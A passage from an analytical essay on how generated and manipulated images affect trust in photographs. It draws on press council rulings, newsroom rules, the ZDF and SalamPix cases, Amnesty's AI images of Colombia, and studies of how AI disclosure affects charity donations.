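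Atencia-Linares and Artiga set out the measure Fallis uses. A picture carries the information that an event happened if such a picture is more likely to appear when the event happened than when it did not. The amount of information depends on the ratio of the two probabilities:

P(picture | event) ÷ P(picture | no event)

Suppose 100 of a region's 1,000 villages flooded this week. Pictures of a flooded street circulate under the names of 60 flooded villages, and also of nine dry ones because people have posted old photographs with the wrong date. The probability of having such a picture is 60% for a flooded village and 1% for a dry one, a ratio of 60. Then people attach unlabelled illustrations to real places until 90 dry villages have a convincing flood picture. In the last row of the table, enough of these illustrations keep their labels for viewers to dismiss the pictures of 54 dry villages.

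| Situation | Flooded villages with a convincing picture | Dry villages with a convincing picture | Ratio | Chance that a pictured village really flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only misdated photographs | 60 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 60 | 87% |
| Unlabelled illustrations as well | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 6 | 40% |
| Many illustrations keep their labels | 60 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 15 | 63% |

In the invented figures, genuine photographs lose value although nobody has altered them. This happens whether the people who spread the illustrations were lying or mistaken. The pictures still have some value in the second row, because seeing one raises the probability of a flood in a village from 10% to 40%. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis went further and said that if fakes became cheap and easy to make, photographs and videos would prove no more than drawings do.

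Harris's argument covers only relevant and convincing fakes, so generated pictures of footballers do not make flood photographs less informative. But the fakes do not have to exist yet. If a banknote is very easy to forge, its appearance is weak evidence that it is genuine, even when few forgeries are in circulation. Harris concludes that the probable existence of fakes is enough to threaten knowledge. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, compares the problem to a well-known puzzle in which a traveller happens to look at the only real barn in a district full of painted fronts. The traveller's belief is true, but only by luck. Matthews argues that, on one leading account of knowledge, people who watch genuine online videos among deepfakes face a similar difficulty.

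Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that fakes reduce information but deny that the threat is serious. They point out that animal signals survive mimicry because several things keep most of them honest: senders and receivers share interests, some signals are physically hard to fake, faking usually burdens the sender more than honesty does, and other animals may punish cheats. Photography has similar protections. They also argue that it can be rational to rely on a signal that is often false if mistakes do little harm. A person downstream who sees a flood picture with a 40% chance of being true should probably still move the car uphill, because moving it unnecessarily does much less harm than leaving it in a flood.

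In 2022, Atencia-Linares and Artiga could say that a convincing fake took more skill and effort than a snapshot. That argument is weaker now, because the charity only had to type a description, which is easier than sending a photographer to a flood. Atencia-Linares and Artiga allow that photographs could lose their value as signals if true and false ones became equally easy to make. Shared interests and punishment still help keep photographs reliable, since a charity wants donors to trust it and a newspaper can dismiss a photographer. But people can punish a publisher only if they know who it is, and the people in the family chat don't know who published the picture.

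### Recordings as a check on testimony

Rini worries less that people will believe fakes than that they will stop believing recordings. Recordings can correct what people say. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, denied harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him, and he had to resign after she released the audio. Rini thinks the indirect effect of recordings is more important. People who know that somebody may have recorded an event have a reason to describe it honestly and carefully, even if no recording ever appears. An official who wants to say that the flood wall held has to consider that villagers may have filmed it failing. Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because they keep testimony reliable in these ways.

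The liar's dividend weakens recordings as a check on testimony, and mistaken suspicion can do damage too. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents said it was machine-generated. This now seems unlikely, but according to Rini the accusation contributed to a failed coup. If such disputes became common, Rini argues, people would treat recordings as just more testimony, and recordings could no longer serve as a check on it.

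An obvious objection is that people have lived with faked photographs for decades without such a collapse. Rini replies that video is more gripping than a still picture, and that machine learning can produce new fakes in huge numbers and as fast as critics ask for more evidence. Rini also suggests that video has supported trust in photographs all along, because people who doubt a photograph ask to see the footage. Rini thereby concedes that still photographs may already have become mere testimony. The charity's still picture therefore does less direct damage to the backstop than a generated video appeal would.

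Habgood-Coote questions the idea that people who trust a news photograph are simply using their eyes. On this view, they are relying on a practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, in which colleagues punish those who cheat. Fakes make that practice less reliable, but recordings remain the same kind of evidence. Habgood-Coote adds that different sources of testimony may be able to check one another, in which case recordings need not be the foundation for everything else. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also disputes Rini's and Fallis's predictions, and argues that deepfake technology is poorly suited to making believable political misinformation. This argument may be less reassuring about a picture of an anonymous woman in a flood, because viewers know nothing about her that could make them doubt it.

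The history of photography offers some support for Habgood-Coote. After the Paris Commune's revolutionary government fell in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold montages of its alleged atrocities. He photographed actors, replaced their heads with those of real people and added dates and names. In the 1930s a historian still took the montages for real photographs of staged events. Photography nevertheless remained useful as evidence, and newspaper photographs became more trustworthy as the profession changed. In the 1880s American journalists used "fake" as a neutral word for adding colour to a story. By the late 1890s they used it as an insult, and news photographers later used it against colleagues who altered pictures.

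Rini suspects that recording has made people more truthful but offers examples rather than measurements, so Habgood-Coote's account of gradual damage is safer for still pictures. If trust in photographs depends on publishers keeping to shared rules, a respected charity that omits a label may do more harm than an anonymous prankster, because people rely on the charity to follow those rules.

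## What do press codes and press councils require?

Press codes contain many of journalists' shared rules about pictures, and press councils use these codes to judge complaints from readers. The councils have little power to punish. The Conseil de presse du Québec (2024) covers every news outlet in the province, member or not, but can impose only a moral sanction. In the United States, nobody enforces the code of the Society of Professional Journalists. The society's members approved a new version in October 2026, the first revision in 12 years, according to SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). Noveck (2026), in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, gives the rapid emergence of AI as the first reason for the update.

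The codes differ on photorealistic generated pictures like the charity's flood illustration. Some allow news publishers to use them with a notice explaining what they are. Under others, journalists should not make them for most purposes, because too many readers will miss the notice.

### Codes that accept a labelled illustration

Guideline 2.2 of Deutscher Presserat's *Publizistische Grundsätze (Pressekodex)* (2025), the code of Germany's press council, covers the *Symbolbild*, or symbolic picture, which stands for a subject without recording it. If someone reading quickly could take an illustration, especially a photograph, for a documentary picture, the publisher must make clear what it is. The guideline lists substitute pictures, such as the same subject photographed on another occasion, as well as re-enacted scenes, artificially visualised events, photomontages and other alterations.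 The notice must be easy to see and belongs in the caption or the related text.

The test is what a hasty reader would think, so a publisher can't defend a picture by showing that a careful reader could have worked out what it was. Time's "photo illustration" credit on the contents page would have failed this test.

In September 2024, Deutscher Presserat's *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024) confirmed that the code covers AI and announced a new passage in the preamble, under which publishers are responsible for all their editorial content, however they produced it. The council saw no need to require labels on AI-written text, but it said that newsrooms must label pictures made with AI as symbolic pictures, so that nobody thinks they show reality. It said it had already applied guideline 2.2 to complaints about such pictures. Read literally, the statement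 covers even a generated cartoon, which the guideline would not cover because nobody would take it for a documentary picture.

IPSO, a British press regulator, also relies on its existing rules. Steigenberger's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* explains that the Editors' Code applies to all published content, regardless of the tools used to make it. Such general rules can be effective. In March 2026 the German council reprimanded the website Business Insider for publishing a first-person account of working from home with a toddler under the name of an author who was really AI. Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026) records that the complaints committee found a serious breach of the duty of care, although the code has no rule on labelling AI text.

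One weakness of the German approach is that the word "Symbolbild" describes how a picture is used but not its origin. The same word can appear under an ordinary photograph, as an Austrian case shows. In November 2025 the website grazer.at illustrated an article about a study of shopping habits in Graz with a stock photograph of a nearly empty shopping street, credited to "GETTY". The caption remarked on how deserted the city centre often is on Saturdays. A reader complained that the photograph was taken on a public holiday during the pandemic. The editor replied that the supplier's site gave an upload date in August 2020, a Friday, and that the picture only illustrated the study's findings. The Österreichischer Presserat (2026), Austria's press council, opened no formal proceedings but asked the editor to delete the photograph or mark it as symbolic.

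If the flood charity wrote only "Symbolbild" under its picture, readers would learn that the woman might not be a victim of this flood, but they could still take her for a real woman in another flood. The charity's own caption covers both points. The EU's labelling duty, which does concern the image's origin, applies separately.

A New Zealand ruling is more exact about where a notice should go. In April 2023 the Wairarapa Times-Age, a local newspaper, reported that a shortage of doctors had forced Masterton Medical, the region's biggest medical provider, to stop taking new patients. The front page showed the centre's sign next to another that read "NO MORE NEW PATIENTS". The second sign never existed; the paper had added it with editing software, not an AI generator. The credit read "PHOTO/FILE". Several patients then contacted the centre, worried that it would stop seeing them.

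In *Masterton Medical against the Wairarapa Times-Age* (2023), the newspaper blamed an inexperienced designer for a picture's credit and suggested that it should have read "Graphic". The New Zealand Media Council called that wording inadequate. Its principle on photographs requires editors to note and explain any technical manipulation that could mislead readers. The council wanted words such as "Digitally altered image" in the caption, since readers could miss the small space for photo credits. It also upheld a complaint about corrections, because the paper had corrected the picture online but had not told its print readers while the case was pending.

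### The French objection to captions

The CDJM, a French council of journalists, publishers and members of the public, doubts that a caption is enough. *First opinion of the Council for Journalistic Ethics and Mediation* (Blocman, 2025) covers the council's July 2023 recommendation on AI and its first ruling on the subject. The recommendation permits AI-generated drawings, artist's views and reconstructions if the publisher tells the audience and leaves no doubt that they are artificial. But journalists should not generate images, sounds or videos so realistic that they are likely to mislead people or leave them unsure by presenting information contrary to the facts.

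The recommendation makes an exception for stories about the creation and circulation of false images. A newsroom may show a realistic fake in such a story, but should add a visible and explicit notice to limit the risk of misleading people, "particularly in the event of re-use". The recommendation does not specify where the notice should go, but it is best read as calling for a label on the image itself, since a caption is usually lost when somebody copies a picture.

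The first ruling concerned Jeuxvideo.com, a French video game website. It had published an article about a survey which concluded that Generation Z has trouble being punctual. The author joked that the survey would infuriate Steve Jobs, the late co-founder of Apple, and the site added an AI-generated picture of Jobs, his face contorted in anger. A member of the public complained in March 2025. After the council contacted the site, the editors added the words "Image generated by AI".

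In its opinion of July 2025, the council found a breach of accuracy but rejected the complaint that an angry portrait offended Jobs's dignity. The site had published the picture without a label, which was enough to uphold the complaint, but the council also said that a label in the caption or the tool's name in the credit is not sufficient, because this information "may, in reality, escape a large proportion of readers or viewers". It concluded that newsrooms should give priority to what is real, meaning the work of photojournalists, and should not generate pictures realistic enough to mislead.

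The claim about captions is plausible, because the label under the picture did little to help readers in the experiment by Adena and colleagues. But the claim does not by itself justify a ban, because an editor could instead put the label on the image or choose a style that nobody would mistake for a photograph. The council's own advice on re-use implies that a more visible notice reduces the risk.

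Jobs died in 2011, so few readers can have thought that the picture showed him reacting to the survey. They might have taken it for a real photograph of him in a rage, which is a smaller mistake than believing in a false news event. The council still called the publication of a fake a major breach of professional ethics, so it seems to object to a convincing false photograph even when the article misleads nobody about the news.

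### Rules that anticipate copying

Quebec's press council addressed copying more directly than the others. Under principle 14.7 of its guide, adopted in April 2024, publishers must clearly identify text, images and sound that are substantially AI-generated. The identification must be built into the content and, as far as possible, inseparable from it, so that nobody can share the content without it. The obvious way to comply for a picture is to put a label on the image. Content Credentials are also part of the file, but most viewers can't see them, so they would hardly count as clear identification.

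None of these codes governs charities, so the table shows how they would apply if a newspaper had published the flood picture with its caption but no label on the image.

| Code | Main condition for a photorealistic generated picture | Where the notice belongs | Would the captioned flood picture pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Readers must learn that it is symbolic | Caption or related text | Probably |
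| New Zealand | Editors must note and explain misleading manipulation | Caption, and not only the credit | Probably |
| Quebec | Clear identification as AI-generated | In the content, inseparable if possible | Probably not |
| France | Not allowed if its realism is likely to mislead, except in stories about fakes | Visible and explicit, in those stories | Probably not |

The outcome is least certain in France. A newspaper could argue that the flood really happened, so the picture gives no information contrary to the facts. But the woman in it is no more real than Jobs's anger was, and the council did not accept that a caption could correct that.

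The picture would comply with the German and New Zealand codes, even though a reader's screenshot would lose the caption. Both codes also require corrections, and the German code requires publishers to connect an online correction to the original item, but that does not help someone who has only a copy. Quebec's rule requires publishers to do more before publication, while they still control the file.

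### Newsroom rules

Large newsrooms often set stricter rules than the press codes do. *AP creates AI guidelines* (Bauder, 2023) reports that the Associated Press told its staff in August 2023 not to use generative AI to create publishable content or images. The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI* adds that the agency prohibited the use of AI to alter photographs, video or audio, and required accurate attribution for AI-generated illustrations in news stories. The ban on creating images and the attribution rule are consistent if the attribution rule is meant for generated pictures that are themselves in the news. AP revised its guidelines in 2026. The permitted uses listed in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) include research, translation, transcription and headlines, but not making pictures.

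The BBC bars generative AI from creating content for news and current affairs, according to Broadcast's *The BBC has set out new rules for applying AI to shows*. Where programme makers may use it, they must disclose its use in a way that suits the programme. One reason the BBC gives for the ban is that the tools draw on inaccurate material from the internet. That reason applies more to generated text than to a picture that nobody offers as evidence.

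The New York Times and Reuters were strict about altered photographs before image generators existed, as the Times memo to freelancers and the Hajj case show.

A picture agency has a particular reason to ban AI-generated illustrations, because its customers crop its pictures and write their own captions, so it cannot be sure that a label will reach the public. A newspaper that makes an illustration for its own page at least controls the first publication.

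### ZDF and the Sora watermark

In February 2026 the German public broadcaster ZDF broke one of these rules on its main evening news programme, *heute journal*. The report was about raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants. One clip appeared to show ICE officers separating a mother from her children, while the narrator said the officers take children away from their parents. OpenAI's video generator Sora had produced the clip, and its watermark was clearly visible. heise online's *ZDF* notes other clues, including an invented official crest and a generic uniform. A second clip, of police leading a child away, was real but came from Florida in 2022.

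The presenter had told viewers that many videos of ICE operations were circulating online and that not all of them were real. This warning may have made matters worse, because the report did not identify any of its clips as fake and viewers could reasonably assume that ZDF had checked them.

ZDF changed its explanation several times over the next few days. On Monday it said that a technical error had stopped the AI label from transferring with the report. But when ZDF put the report back in its online library, it had cut the clip instead of adding the label, and it explained in a caption only that it had changed the video "for editorial reasons". On Tuesday the broadcaster apologised, withdrew the report from all its platforms and broadcast a correction in the same programme.

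That correction showed that a label would not have made the clip acceptable. ZDF's internal rule, quoted in Briegleb's *The AI images in the "heute journal" are a serious breach*, excludes AI-generated images and videos of "people, events, and political contexts" from its news. By Wednesday ZDF was blaming the report's author for carelessness and the editorial team for an inadequate check.

AFP's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images* reports that ZDF recalled its New York correspondent. The version of her report that ZDF showed on 13 February was accurate, and the two misleading clips appeared only in the updated version two days later. Briegleb suspects that the programme's own editors inserted them to make the report more emotional. ZDF holds the correspondent responsible, and neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. ZDF announced training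 for its staff.

The editorial check failed. The on-image mark had survived every copy between the generator and the broadcast, which a caption could not have done, but the people preparing the report missed it, ignored it or did not understand it. A watermark with a product's name is also a poor label, because viewers who have never heard of Sora learn nothing from it. The words "AI-generated" would have been harder for the editors to overlook and easier for viewers to understand.

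### SalamPix and the picture agencies

The ZDF clip came from the open internet, where journalists expect to find fakes. A few weeks later, several newsrooms published fabricated or altered pictures obtained from reputable agencies. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026), an article by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, traces them to SalamPix, an Iranian picture agency. SalamPix supplied pictures of Iran to the French agency Abaca Press. Abaca passed them to other agencies, including the German firms dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago, which offered them to newspapers and broadcasters.

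The affair became public in early March, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, removed about 1,000 Iran pictures from its database because it suspected that some were AI-manipulated. RTL Nieuws, a Dutch news service, found that it had used three of the fakes and publicly explained which pictures it had taken down and why. The German magazine Der Spiegel then admitted that it had also used SalamPix material.

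The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* reports that Der Spiegel asked Neuramancer, an image forensics company, to examine five suspicious pictures. Neuramancer judged three to be probably AI-generated: an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, the Iranian leader Ali Khamenei with his son, and an embassy building in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, contained traces of the image generator Flux 2. The fifth, a photograph of schoolgirls, showed no sign of manipulation. Many other German outlets, including Die Zeit, Stern and Süddeutsche Zeitung, had also used SalamPix pictures.

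An Iranian photographer admitted supplying the agency with pictures without disclosing that they came from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the armed forces with a large propaganda operation. The pictures were therefore mislabelled from the start, and the error went undetected because each buyer trusted the seller's checks. Der Spiegel had obtained pictures through three German agencies, but these were not independent sources, since all three had the material from Abaca.

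German law encourages this trust through the agency privilege, which generally allows news outlets to rely on the authenticity of verified material from the agencies they work with. The privilege is practical because no picture desk could examine every picture it receives. Deutsche Welle alone has received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day in 2026. A desk could, however, look more closely at the few it publishes. When Deutsche Welle did, it found nonsense lettering on a wall in one SalamPix picture and mismatched shoes on a gunman in another. It also found typical generator errors in a picture supposedly taken at a protest in November 2022, so fakes may have been in picture archives for more than three years.

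After the discovery, dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago blocked SalamPix, and agencies sent "kill notices", which tell customers to stop using a picture. Deutsche Welle deleted all its SalamPix pictures and put a correction under each article it changed. The BVPA, the association of German picture agencies, met industry representatives on 5 June and published a position paper, *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (2026), on 24 June. In it, the BVPA says that nobody can guarantee that every picture is authentic. It says agencies check a picture's origin, metadata and plausibility, while verification and the final decision to publish remain a central task of picture desks. It also asks customers who want higher standards to help pay for them.

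The BVPA is right that no check is perfect, but its position is hard to reconcile with the agency privilege. Under that privilege, a newsroom may rely on the agency, yet the agency expects the newsroom to verify the picture. The paper calls for dialogue and practicable standards but does not commit BVPA members to any specific new check. Unless agencies and newsrooms agree who examines what, another mislabelled picture could get past both.

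The SalamPix pictures were not honest illustrations, but an honest one could follow the same route if an intermediary dropped its label. If the news blogger in the flood example sold the charity's picture to a small agency with the caption "A villager wades to safety on Tuesday", a larger agency that then bought it would be in the same position as Abaca.

### Should newsrooms use labelled illustrations at all?

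Editors who want to use generated illustrations can argue that the alternative is often worse. For some subjects, no photograph exists. Notebookcheck, a technology website, asked its readers whether an article about an unreleased games console should carry a generated picture of the new device or an official photograph of the old one. The photograph is real, but it shows the wrong product. The photograph of the deserted street in Graz was also real, and it could mislead readers more than a clearly labelled invention. Generated pictures can also represent people whom a photograph might endanger. The German council's approach supports these editors to some extent, because the council judges what readers will believe, not which tool made the picture.

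The Wairarapa Times-Age also argued that its invented sign gave accurate information, because Masterton Medical really had stopped taking new patients and said so on its own website. The Media Council accepted this but pointed out that the sign also looked like a rude announcement and suggested that crowds of patients had forced the centre to put it up. In the article, the centre had explained its staff shortage with regret. An illustration has to include details that the facts do not supply, and those details can change what readers think even when the main point is true. A caption reading "Digitally altered image" would have told readers that the picture was not a plain photograph, but it would not have corrected the impression that the centre had been rude.

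Briegleb argues that false images in news destroy the trust on which journalism depends. This argument is strongest against unlabelled pictures like ZDF's, but it also applies somewhat to labelled ones. If a news site regularly runs photorealistic illustrations, readers have to check every caption to know whether a picture is a photograph, and many do not check captions. Der Spiegel calls AI-generated images in news reporting a clear taboo, so its readers do not have to check, as long as its suppliers are honest.

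The CDJM's preference for photojournalists is less persuasive as a general rule. It makes sense where a newsroom could have bought a photograph but generated a picture to save money. It does not help an editor when no photograph of the subject exists, or when showing anyone's face would be unsafe.

News organisations sometimes need to show a realistic generated picture, especially when they report on fakes, and they label such pictures in different ways. Deutsche Welle opened its article on SalamPix with one of the false protest pictures, marked as fake on the image itself so that copies would carry the warning. The Decoder illustrated its report on the affair with a generated picture credited to "Nano Banana Pro prompted by THE DECODER". Readers who do not know that Nano Banana Pro is Google's image generator may not understand the credit, and the CDJM considers this kind of credit insufficient.

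For most other subjects, an editor can avoid the problem by using a drawing that nobody would mistake for a photograph. All four codes in the table leave room for this, and a drawing still looks like a drawing after somebody has cropped off the caption. A drawing would have worked for the unreleased console and for the doctors' shortage in Masterton, where the newspaper could have conveyed the fact without making readers believe that a sign existed.

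## Was labelling enough when charities used generated images?

In 2023, Amnesty International's Norwegian branch put a disclosure on its AI-generated images themselves, which was more thorough labelling than most press codes require. It withdrew the images after an outcry, although its main critics had not accused it of hiding where they came from.

### Amnesty's pictures of Colombia

In April 2021 tens of thousands of Colombians began protesting against a proposed tax increase, corruption and police brutality. The protests lasted for months and dozens of people died, according to Vice's *Amnesty Uses Warped, AI-Generated Images to Portray Police Brutality in Colombia* (2023). PetaPixel's *‘It Devalues Photographers’* cites a UN report that held the police responsible for at least 28 deaths. Amnesty Norway marked the second anniversary with a thread on Twitter.

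Gizmodo described three pictures in the thread: a crowd of police in armour, an officer with a red splotch over his face, and police violently hauling away a protester. Vice also described a picture of a woman in front of flames, with text across it stating that police had raped and insulted women and LGBTI protesters. A small note in the bottom left corner read "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence". Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images* reported that the pictures also appeared on other national Twitter accounts and on an Amnesty Instagram account with over a million followers.

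The pictures contained obvious mistakes. The protester wore a Colombian flag with its stripes in the wrong order, the officers' names were gibberish, and some faces and hands were distorted. TechSpot added that the police uniform was out of date.

Amnesty said it wanted to illustrate the abuses without endangering anyone who was there. Many protesters had covered their faces because they feared the security forces, and those who had not were still at risk. It also said some abuses had happened in the dark, after the security forces cut off the electricity. Amnesty had consulted partner organisations in Colombia before choosing generated images. Gareth Sella, whom Colombian police had blinded in one eye at a protest, supported the decision, according to Pedestrian.TV.

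Sam Gregory, who leads WITNESS, a human rights video network, said the pictures did more harm than good. Activists around the world already had to prove that their footage was real, and Gregory thought Amnesty was making this harder. The media scholar Roland Meyer said the pictures devalued the work of photographers who had documented real abuses. Vice pointed out that thousands of photographs of the protests existed. Amnesty's own thread included an interview with Leidy Cadena Torres, a political scientist who had lost an eye in the protests and later sought asylum in Norway.

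Amnesty deleted the posts. Erika Guevara Rosas, its director for the Americas, said it did not want the criticism to distract people from the victims. Amnesty had no policy on generated images at the time, and it promised not to use any more until it had one.

### What a better label could have changed

A more prominent label would have helped anyone who took the pictures for photographs. The note was small and close to the edge, so people could easily overlook it on a phone or crop it off without losing much of the picture. Amnesty said it had never intended the pictures to be photorealistic. It had used vivid colours, and it said it had left the imperfections in so that viewers could tell the pictures from photographs, but Meyer called them photorealistic. Mistakes are also a poor substitute for a label, because only viewers who know the Colombian flag will notice that the stripes are wrong.

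Another problem was that the note explained how Amnesty had made the pictures, but not which parts were true. Someone who read it next to an accusation of rape might wonder whether Amnesty had invented the accusation too. Amnesty could have avoided this with a clearer label, such as "This woman is not real. Our reports document the abuses."

No label could have resolved Vice's complaints, because it would not have corrected the flag or explained why Amnesty needed invented protesters when it had access to real photographs. A label would not have satisfied Meyer either. A clearer one might even have strengthened Gregory's objection, because a government that wants to dismiss a real video could cite the label as proof that a respected human rights organisation generates pictures of abuses.

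### Poverty pictures of people who do not exist

Critics of aid organisations have a different main concern, "poverty porn", meaning pictures that exploit people's suffering to attract attention or money. In November 2025, Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues warned of AI-generated "poverty porn 2.0" in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, a two-page commentary in The Lancet Global Health.

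Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, collected more than 100 generated images from social media campaigns against hunger and sexual violence, according to DESIblitz. The images included children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress. Alenichev said they copied the "visual grammar of poverty", such as cracked earth and children with empty plates.

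The collection is good evidence that campaigners use generated images and that many of these images repeat old stereotypes. It cannot show how common generated images are, because that would require counting all the pictures in a representative set of campaigns, including ordinary photographs. A collector can also miss unlabelled generated images that look real.

Stock-image websites sell many similar pictures. PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) reported that a search for "poverty" on Freepik returned only AI images, and that Adobe Stock also had scores of them. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, describes pictures of children swimming in rivers of waste and white volunteers embracing grateful African children. Another picture was captioned as a young mother "amidst the chaos of war in Africa", but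 the cafe behind her was intact. The sites clearly marked these pictures as AI, so they did not deceive the buyers, but a buyer can publish a picture without the label. Benest says it is unclear how many charities buy such images, though more of them are making their own.

The best-known examples come from large organisations. Plan International, a children's charity, used AI imagery in a campaign video that was still online in October 2025. DESIblitz reports that the charity has since adopted guidance against using AI to depict individual children. The United Nations published a video with AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict and removed it after The Guardian asked about it. Viewers could learn from a label that the scenes in such a video were artificial, but not which details came from a survivor and which from the software.

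The World Health Organization is one of 17 organisations in *Artificial Authenticity*, a University of East Anglia study published in March 2026. David Girling and Deborah Adesina examined 171 generated images and more than 400 public comments on them. Nearly 70% of the images were meant to look photorealistic, and 51 were about poverty. 85% of the images had an appropriate label, so an organisation's presence in the study does not mean it concealed anything.

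Those labels did not keep the discussion on the cause. Only 80 comments dealt with the humanitarian issue, while 141 were about authenticity and the ethics of AI, and 122 criticised the pictures' technical quality. *Artificial authenticity* (2026), an article by Bond, a network of British aid charities, concludes that labelling "did not help much". This conclusion is too strong, because comments on appeals with ordinary photographs may also stray from the cause, and the published findings give no comparison. The researchers also found that when a campaign had no disclosure, commenters focused on whether the images were artificial. A label at least settles that question, even if people then argue about whether the charity should have used AI.

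Other evidence suggests that labelling is less common than the East Anglian figure of 85%. The Saltways, a film company that works for charities, surveyed 116 British charity communications and fundraising staff between November 2025 and January 2026. *New research and free guidelines for fundraisers using AI-generated imagery* (Bracegirdle, 2026) reports that 19 organisations were using generated images and 18 had tried them and stopped. *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven’t Told Anyone* (Bracegirdle, 2026) reports that more than half of the users, which may be only ten or so organisations, did not label the images. This need not contradict the East Anglian figure, because researchers who collect generated images from public campaigns can find labelled ones most easily, whereas a survey can include images that nobody outside the charity has recognised as generated.

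### Consent, safety and cost

Charities have good reasons to consider generated images. No survivor has to sit for a photographer or worry about who will see the picture in ten years' time. Photographers also do not always obtain consent under fair conditions. *Assembling a global health image*, a study of photographers' experiences, argues that a marketing approach has led them to stage and re-enact stereotypical scenes. It also argues that organisations which ask only for evidence of consent can overlook how it was obtained.

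Bracegirdle replies that a generated image does not protect a real person but replaces her with a composite based on decades of biased pictures. This underestimates the benefit for someone in hiding, since nobody can identify her from a picture she is not in. But she does lose any say in how the charity portrays people like her, unless the charity asks. The charity Breast Cancer Now gave women with incurable breast cancer a say in what the pictures in its "Gallery of Hope" showed. It used AI to show them in the futures they imagined if they had more time, which a camera could not have photographed.

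Cost has mattered more since Britain cut its aid budget and the United States dismantled most of its aid agency. Sadki, of The Geneva Learning Foundation, argues that a ban on generated images would mainly hurt small local organisations. They often have no communications team, and social media algorithms make organisations less visible if they cannot post pictures regularly. This defence is weaker for large charities that can afford photographers.

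### Stereotypes, photographers and denial

*The elephant in the room*, an earlier paper by Alenichev and colleagues, argues that stereotyped output is predictable because a generator trained on millions of biased pictures of Africa will tend to produce more of them. Sadki agrees that the results are harmful but blames the people who commission the images. Long before AI, aid organisations sent photographers to find miserable children and staged scenes to please funders, so a ban on the software might bring back the staged photographs.

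Sadki is right about where the stereotypes came from, but the software still makes a difference. A fundraiser who asks for an ordinary classroom may get a ruined one, and can make 50 versions in an afternoon. Labelling does not solve this, because even if donors know that a particular child is not real, the picture can still reinforce their belief that African children generally look like that. People from the place shown are better able to spot the problem, so the East Anglian researchers recommend having them help write the prompts and approve the final images.

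Photographers, especially local ones, may also lose work. A village group that could never have hired a photographer takes no work from one, but an organisation like Amnesty, which regularly works with photojournalists, cannot use that excuse. Labelling an image does not restore the lost income. Lost commissions also mean fewer people are making the documentary images that charities may later need as evidence. de Laat, Alenichev and colleagues, who organised an exhibition on the subject, list the threat to photographers' jobs among the harms of AI, but they also show that manipulated and staged pictures have a long history in global health.

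The liar's dividend is the strongest objection when a charity accuses a government of abuses. Amnesty's defenders can reply that governments were dismissing genuine videos long before its pictures appeared. Gregory's own account supports this, since WITNESS had spent five years talking to activists who faced such claims. Nobody has measured how much one labelled illustration adds to the problem. But Gregory points out that the harm falls mostly on small local groups, which face much greater pressure than Amnesty and had no say in its decision.

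Generated images are less risky for the flood charity if it only wants money to buy blankets. But if it also accuses officials of neglecting the flood defences, it needs people to trust its photographs, so it should not publish convincing generated images alongside them.

### What disclosure does to donations

Most experiments have found that people respond less well to an appeal when they know AI was involved. Arango, Singaraju and Niininen (2023), in *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads*, ran three studies using generated children's faces. People who knew a face was artificial felt less empathy, expected to feel less guilt if they did not give, and were less willing to donate. They responded better when the charity emphasised an ethical motive for using AI. In extraordinary circumstances, people found generated images acceptable, and the results were similar to those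 for real images.

Baek, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, give more detailed figures from American online panels. In their first experiment, 226 people saw an appeal that used a generated picture, with or without a clear AI disclosure. In a later experiment, 180 people saw an appeal for the conservation charity WWF, with a picture labelled "Generated by artificial intelligence" or credited to a professional wildlife photographer. Participants then said how much of a possible $2 bonus they would donate.

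| Participants | Measure | With the AI line | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 226 | Credibility of the appeal, from 1 to 7 | 3.56 | 4.19 (no line) |
| 226 | Attitude to the appeal, from 1 to 7 | 3.33 | 3.85 (no line) |
| 180 | Credibility of the appeal, from 1 to 7 | 4.59 | 5.54 (photographer credit) |
| 180 | Amount donated, from $0 to $2 | $1.20 | $1.61 (photographer credit) |

The disclosure accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the first experiment's ratings. In the later experiment, donations were about a quarter lower with the AI disclosure, but this result is shaky. It only just reached statistical significance, and Baek and colleagues report standard deviations of $1.32 and $1.35, although amounts between $0 and $2 cannot have a standard deviation much above $1.

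The WWF experiment also used an unusual comparison, because the researchers had made the images with an image generator and the photographer credit was false. It therefore measured what a charity might lose by disclosing AI use instead of falsely crediting a photographer. It did not measure the effect of adding a label to an unlabelled picture. Another experiment, with 360 people, used the same two lines. People who thought of AI as machine-like rated the appeal about 1.4 points less credible with the AI line than with the photographer credit, while those who thought of AI as more human-like rated it 0.6 points lower.

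MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding*, a summary by the philanthropy professor Russell James, describes experiments by Zhao, Zhou and Chen (2026), including a Facebook test of how people behaved outside an online panel. A note that the image was AI-generated reduced clicks on an otherwise identical appeal by about 25%. In a follow-up test, the negative effect disappeared when the charity explained that it used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children". That explanation may not work as well for a photorealistic image of a child, because several of these experiments concerned AI-written appeals or AI used for routine fundraising work. Clicks also don't measure how much people gave.

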